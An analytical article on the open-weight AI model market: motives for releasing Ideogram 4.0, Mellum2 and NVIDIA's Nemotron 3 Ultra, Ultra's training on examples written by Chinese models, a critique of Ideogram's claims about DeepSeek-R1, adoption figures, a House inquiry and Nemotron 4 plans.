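Ideogram has the clearest motive, because it sells the model itself. The free version excludes commercial use and the full-precision weights, so it is much like a trial. It also reaches customers that a website can't serve because they need access to the model's internals. Ideogram names robotics and self-driving laboratories, which could use the model to make training images.

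JetBrains, which released Mellum2 the same week, has a different reason. Brand and Lambert group it with companies that sell products built around AI and train their own small models, partly so that nobody can cut off their access to models. Such a company loses little by publishing the weights, since its customers pay for the product.

These motives help predict whether the releases will continue. Brand and Lambert contrast them with the period when Meta's Llama led Western open models. The reasons for giving models away were less clear then, and they didn't last. NVIDIA has the strongest incentive of the three to keep publishing, because it earns money from the hardware no matter who runs the model. Ideogram's incentive depends on enough free users becoming paying customers.

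### The models that taught Ultra

Some earlier Nemotron models were modified versions of Llama, but NVIDIA trained Ultra's weights from scratch. However, other companies' open models generated a large part of Ultra's worked examples and some of its pretraining text. The table shows the main cases from NVIDIA's technical report, with a dash where the report gives no total.

| Material | Models that helped write it | Examples |
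|---|---|---|
| Summaries of court cases | Qwen3-235B | 5.4 million |
| Mathematics, apart from proofs | DeepSeek V3.2 and V3.2-Speciale | 3.7 million |
| Programming contests | gpt-oss-120b | 3.5 million |
| Chip design | DeepSeek R1, gpt-oss-120b | 1.2 million |
| Command-line sessions | DeepSeek V3.2 | 370,000 |
| CUDA programs | DeepSeek R1, gpt-oss-120b | 100,000 |
| Web search | MiniMax 2.1 and 2.5, GLM-5.1, gpt-oss-120b | – |
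| Software repair | MiniMax M2.5, Qwen3-Coder-480B | – |
| Chat | GLM-5 | – |

Every model in the table is Chinese except OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which wrote nearly as many contest examples as DeepSeek's models wrote for mathematics. These counts don't show how much Ultra learned from each model, because a search session with dozens of steps can contain far more text than a mathematics answer.

NVIDIA trained Ultra on output from Chinese models because they were the best open models in early 2026, and several had licences that allowed this. Ultra still didn't become as good as the models that produced its training examples. GLM-5.1, which wrote some of the hardest search examples, requiring 50 to 100 searches each, was clearly better than Ultra at finding facts on the web.

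The examples could also have passed on the weaknesses or political leanings of the models that wrote them. That seems unlikely for mathematics or command-line work and more likely for chat, where GLM-5 wrote several replies to each prompt and a scoring model picked the best. Only a test designed to detect these effects could show whether this happened.

Ultra doesn't need any of these models to run, but if DeepSeek disappeared, NVIDIA would lose a source of examples for its next model.

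DeepSeek and MiniMax models both wrote examples for Ultra. US lawmakers have been investigating whether those two companies and Moonshot AI copied abilities from closed American models by collecting those models' answers without permission, as Jones (2026) reported in April in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. If they did, some of those abilities may have passed through the open Chinese models to Ultra, but nobody has shown to what extent.

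Some companies built on other companies' models. JD.com, a Chinese retailer, reportedly built its video model JoyAI-Echo on LTX-2.3, an open model from the Israeli company Lightricks. NVIDIA fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 4B to make the small safety checker it released alongside Nemotron 3 Ultra.

### Ideogram's warning about Chinese models

Ideogram argued in its press release that governments, defence contractors and regulated businesses should be wary of Chinese open models. It promised that version 4.0 had "no embedded political alignment in the weights" and no exposure to Chinese data handling. It didn't mention that version 4.0 uses Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B to interpret every caption.

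This undermines the argument more than it endangers users. Qwen runs on the customer's own machine and sends nothing to China. It also doesn't write replies, so it can't refuse a question or insert a slogan. But the image network uses Qwen's numbers to interpret each caption, and Ideogram gives no evidence that those numbers are free of political influence. A buyer whose rules forbid Chinese-origin weights would have to ask whether Ideogram 4.0 complies.

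A Chinese image model running on a customer's own computer also keeps prompts private, so Ideogram's point about data handling applies only to hosted Chinese services and doesn't help someone choose between downloadable models.

Ideogram supports its warning with three figures about DeepSeek-R1, a language model from January 2025, and attributes them only to "independent evaluations". It writes that R1 was 11 times more likely than "Western alternatives" to produce dangerous output and four times more likely to write insecure code. These two figures match results that Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security products, published in early 2025. For both, Enkrypt compared R1 only with OpenAI's o1.

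The third figure is that prompts about Chinese political topics raise the rate of insecure code by roughly 50%. It appears to come from the security company CrowdStrike, which reported in November 2025 that the increase could be up to 50%. Ideogram presented that maximum as a typical value. In CrowdStrike's leading example, R1 wrote code with serious flaws 19% of the time normally and 27% of the time when the prompt mentioned an industrial system in Tibet, an increase of about 42%.

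R1 did have security problems, and the US government's CAISI found that agents based on a later version were unusually easy to hijack. But all three of Ideogram's figures describe R1, a language model that was well over a year old by June. They don't show that image models from Tencent or Alibaba, Ideogram's actual competitors, are unsafe. Ideogram is also inconsistent about its own location, promising weights "under a US-headquartered jurisdiction" in one heading of the release but giving its headquarters as Toronto at the end.

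### How much people use the three models

Over 30 days in August, NVIDIA counted 52 million calls to Ultra on its free hosted service and 65 million to the smaller Nemotron 3 Super. A single task can account for many of these calls, because NVIDIA designed the models for agents that make thousands of calls over several hours. At 1,000 calls per task, Ultra's total would cover 52,000 tasks. Because the service is free, the counts don't measure how many people would pay for the model. They also exclude calls made through other hosts or on users' own servers.

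The search company Perplexity is one of the best-known names linked to Ultra. In December 2025, six months before Ultra came out, its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, described sending suitable work to "fine-tuned open models, like Nemotron 3 Ultra", and other work to closed ones. In August, NVIDIA still listed Perplexity among companies that "are deploying" Nemotron. This suggests the plan went ahead, but doesn't show how much Perplexity uses Ultra.

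Better evidence comes from software that developers have adapted to Nemotron 3 Ultra. LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, tuned one of its systems for Ultra and reported running costs one-tenth those of leading closed models. Ultra is also OpenClaw's default NVIDIA model.

There seem to be no published download totals for Ultra, Gemma 4 12B or Ideogram 4.0 alone, but some exist for larger groups of models. NVIDIA counted about 19 million downloads in 30 days for the 50 most popular Nemotron entries on Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported 418 million downloads for Google's open models in 2026 up to mid-August, or about 56 million a month. Alibaba claimed more than 3 billion for Qwen in six months, or over 500 million a month. Alibaba's self-reported figure may include sites other than Hugging Face, and automated requests inflate all such totals, but Qwen's lead is too large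 for these problems to explain easily.

Google does better in derived models, the versions that other people make by fine-tuning or compressing an original. It ranked second with 82,506 derivatives, behind Qwen with 151,448, according to Hugging Face's August report as quoted by Constellation Research. Google's total covers far more than Gemma 4. The faster versions of Ideogram 4.0 from fal and Pruna AI show that other companies considered the model worth developing, but not how many customers it has.

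### What American companies chose

On 20 November, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of the House committees on homeland security and on China, reported on their committees' seven-month inquiry into why American companies use Chinese open models. They concluded that the models are widely used in the American economy and that the US lacks open alternatives that match them on price and performance, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

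Their three case studies show how differently companies use such models:

- Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support.
- Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its main model on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5.
- DoorDash has approved and deployed several families of Chinese models.

*China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that all three companies told the committees they choose models on performance, cost, speed and flexibility. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones.

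However, quality is probably a bigger obstacle to choosing Ultra than price. In November, Ultra cost somewhat more than the typical large open model but scored far lower. The case studies aren't a proper test of this, because Airbnb and Anysphere chose their models before Ultra existed.

Anysphere's choice is still awkward for NVIDIA. The company had been on NVIDIA's list of early Nemotron adopters since December 2025, and in March it joined the Nemotron Coalition, a group of companies that NVIDIA brought together to develop open models. That same month, it released a model based on Kimi, a Chinese model, for its most important product.

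Garbarino and Moolenaar made 12 recommendations. They want the government to ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, remove them from sensitive roles in critical infrastructure, and strengthen American open models. Uren praises the idea of strengthening American models but finds the report vague on security. The chairs warn that ordinary tests might miss problems in Chinese models, but Uren points out that this could be true of any AI system. DoorDash already treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrustworthy, which is a sensible precaution whatever country the model comes from.

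Restricting Chinese models could conflict with the goal of improving American ones. A ban on using Chinese models in government wouldn't have stopped NVIDIA from training Ultra on their output. A wider ban might have, which would probably have made Ultra worse.

### Have American open models won users from Chinese ones?

The available figures don't give a clear answer because they don't provide the same measure from before and after June. Stanford researchers found that Chinese developers had 17.1% of all Hugging Face downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, and American developers had 15.8%, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. For language models between February 2025 and February 2026, Hugging Face put the Chinese share at 41% and the American share at 36.5%, according to DonanımHaber's *Çin'in açık kaynaklı yapay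 zekâ stratejisi meyve verdi*. China's lead was modest in both periods, but both ended before the June releases.

In August, Stan (2026, *Hugging Face CEO*) again gave the Chinese share as 41%. This is probably a repeat of the spring figure, so it doesn't show that the share held steady through the summer.

Evidence from after June suggests that Chinese models remained popular. In August, 60% of the tokens that Americans requested through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, went to open-weight models, mostly Chinese ones. OpenRouter's customers aren't typical, because they include many developers looking for low prices, and its figures leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. The figures also leave out companies that run open models on their own servers, which is why the House report warns that such data could greatly understate the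 use of Chinese models.

The number of Qwen derivatives also kept growing. Hugging Face counted 180 to 210 new ones a day in the first seven months of the year. By 30 November the total had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's autumn survey. That is at least 170 a day since mid-August, so the June releases caused no obvious break in the trend. Chinese models also held most of the places among the most popular open models on Hugging Face.

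American open models may well have more users than before, since NVIDIA and Google both report substantial use, but none of these figures shows people leaving Chinese models for American ones. Users are more clearly moving from closed American models to open ones, many of them Chinese. Nolan (2026) described more businesses warming to Chinese models in August as the gap in quality closed. Hugging Face used a Chinese model that summer to investigate a break-in by American AI agents.

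### Nemotron 4

NVIDIA announced its next attempt, Nemotron 4, soon after Jensen Huang returned as chief executive in November. It will come in three versions: Ultra for planning and the hardest tasks, Super for agents, and Lightning for routine work at low cost. Super is due first, in early 2027, so there was nothing to download or test by early December.

NVIDIA promises up to five times the throughput for Nemotron 4 Super, about what it promised for Nemotron 3 Ultra. The earlier model's advantage turned out to depend heavily on the task and the rival it was compared with. NVIDIA also says a new architecture will keep agents fast as their context grows. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington* links the timing to tighter export controls and falling GPU rental prices in some regions, both of which give NVIDIA more reason to encourage customers elsewhere to run models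 themselves.

This time NVIDIA is sharing the work more openly. In March it announced that Nemotron 4 would be built on a base model developed jointly with the French company Mistral. Its partners on Super also include Perplexity, South Korea's NAVER, and H Company, which made the Holo model in Mustar's follow-up post. If the collaboration produces a stronger model than Ultra, it could give companies like Airbnb and Anysphere a serious alternative to Qwen and Kimi, but by then those companies will also be comparing it with newer Chinese models.
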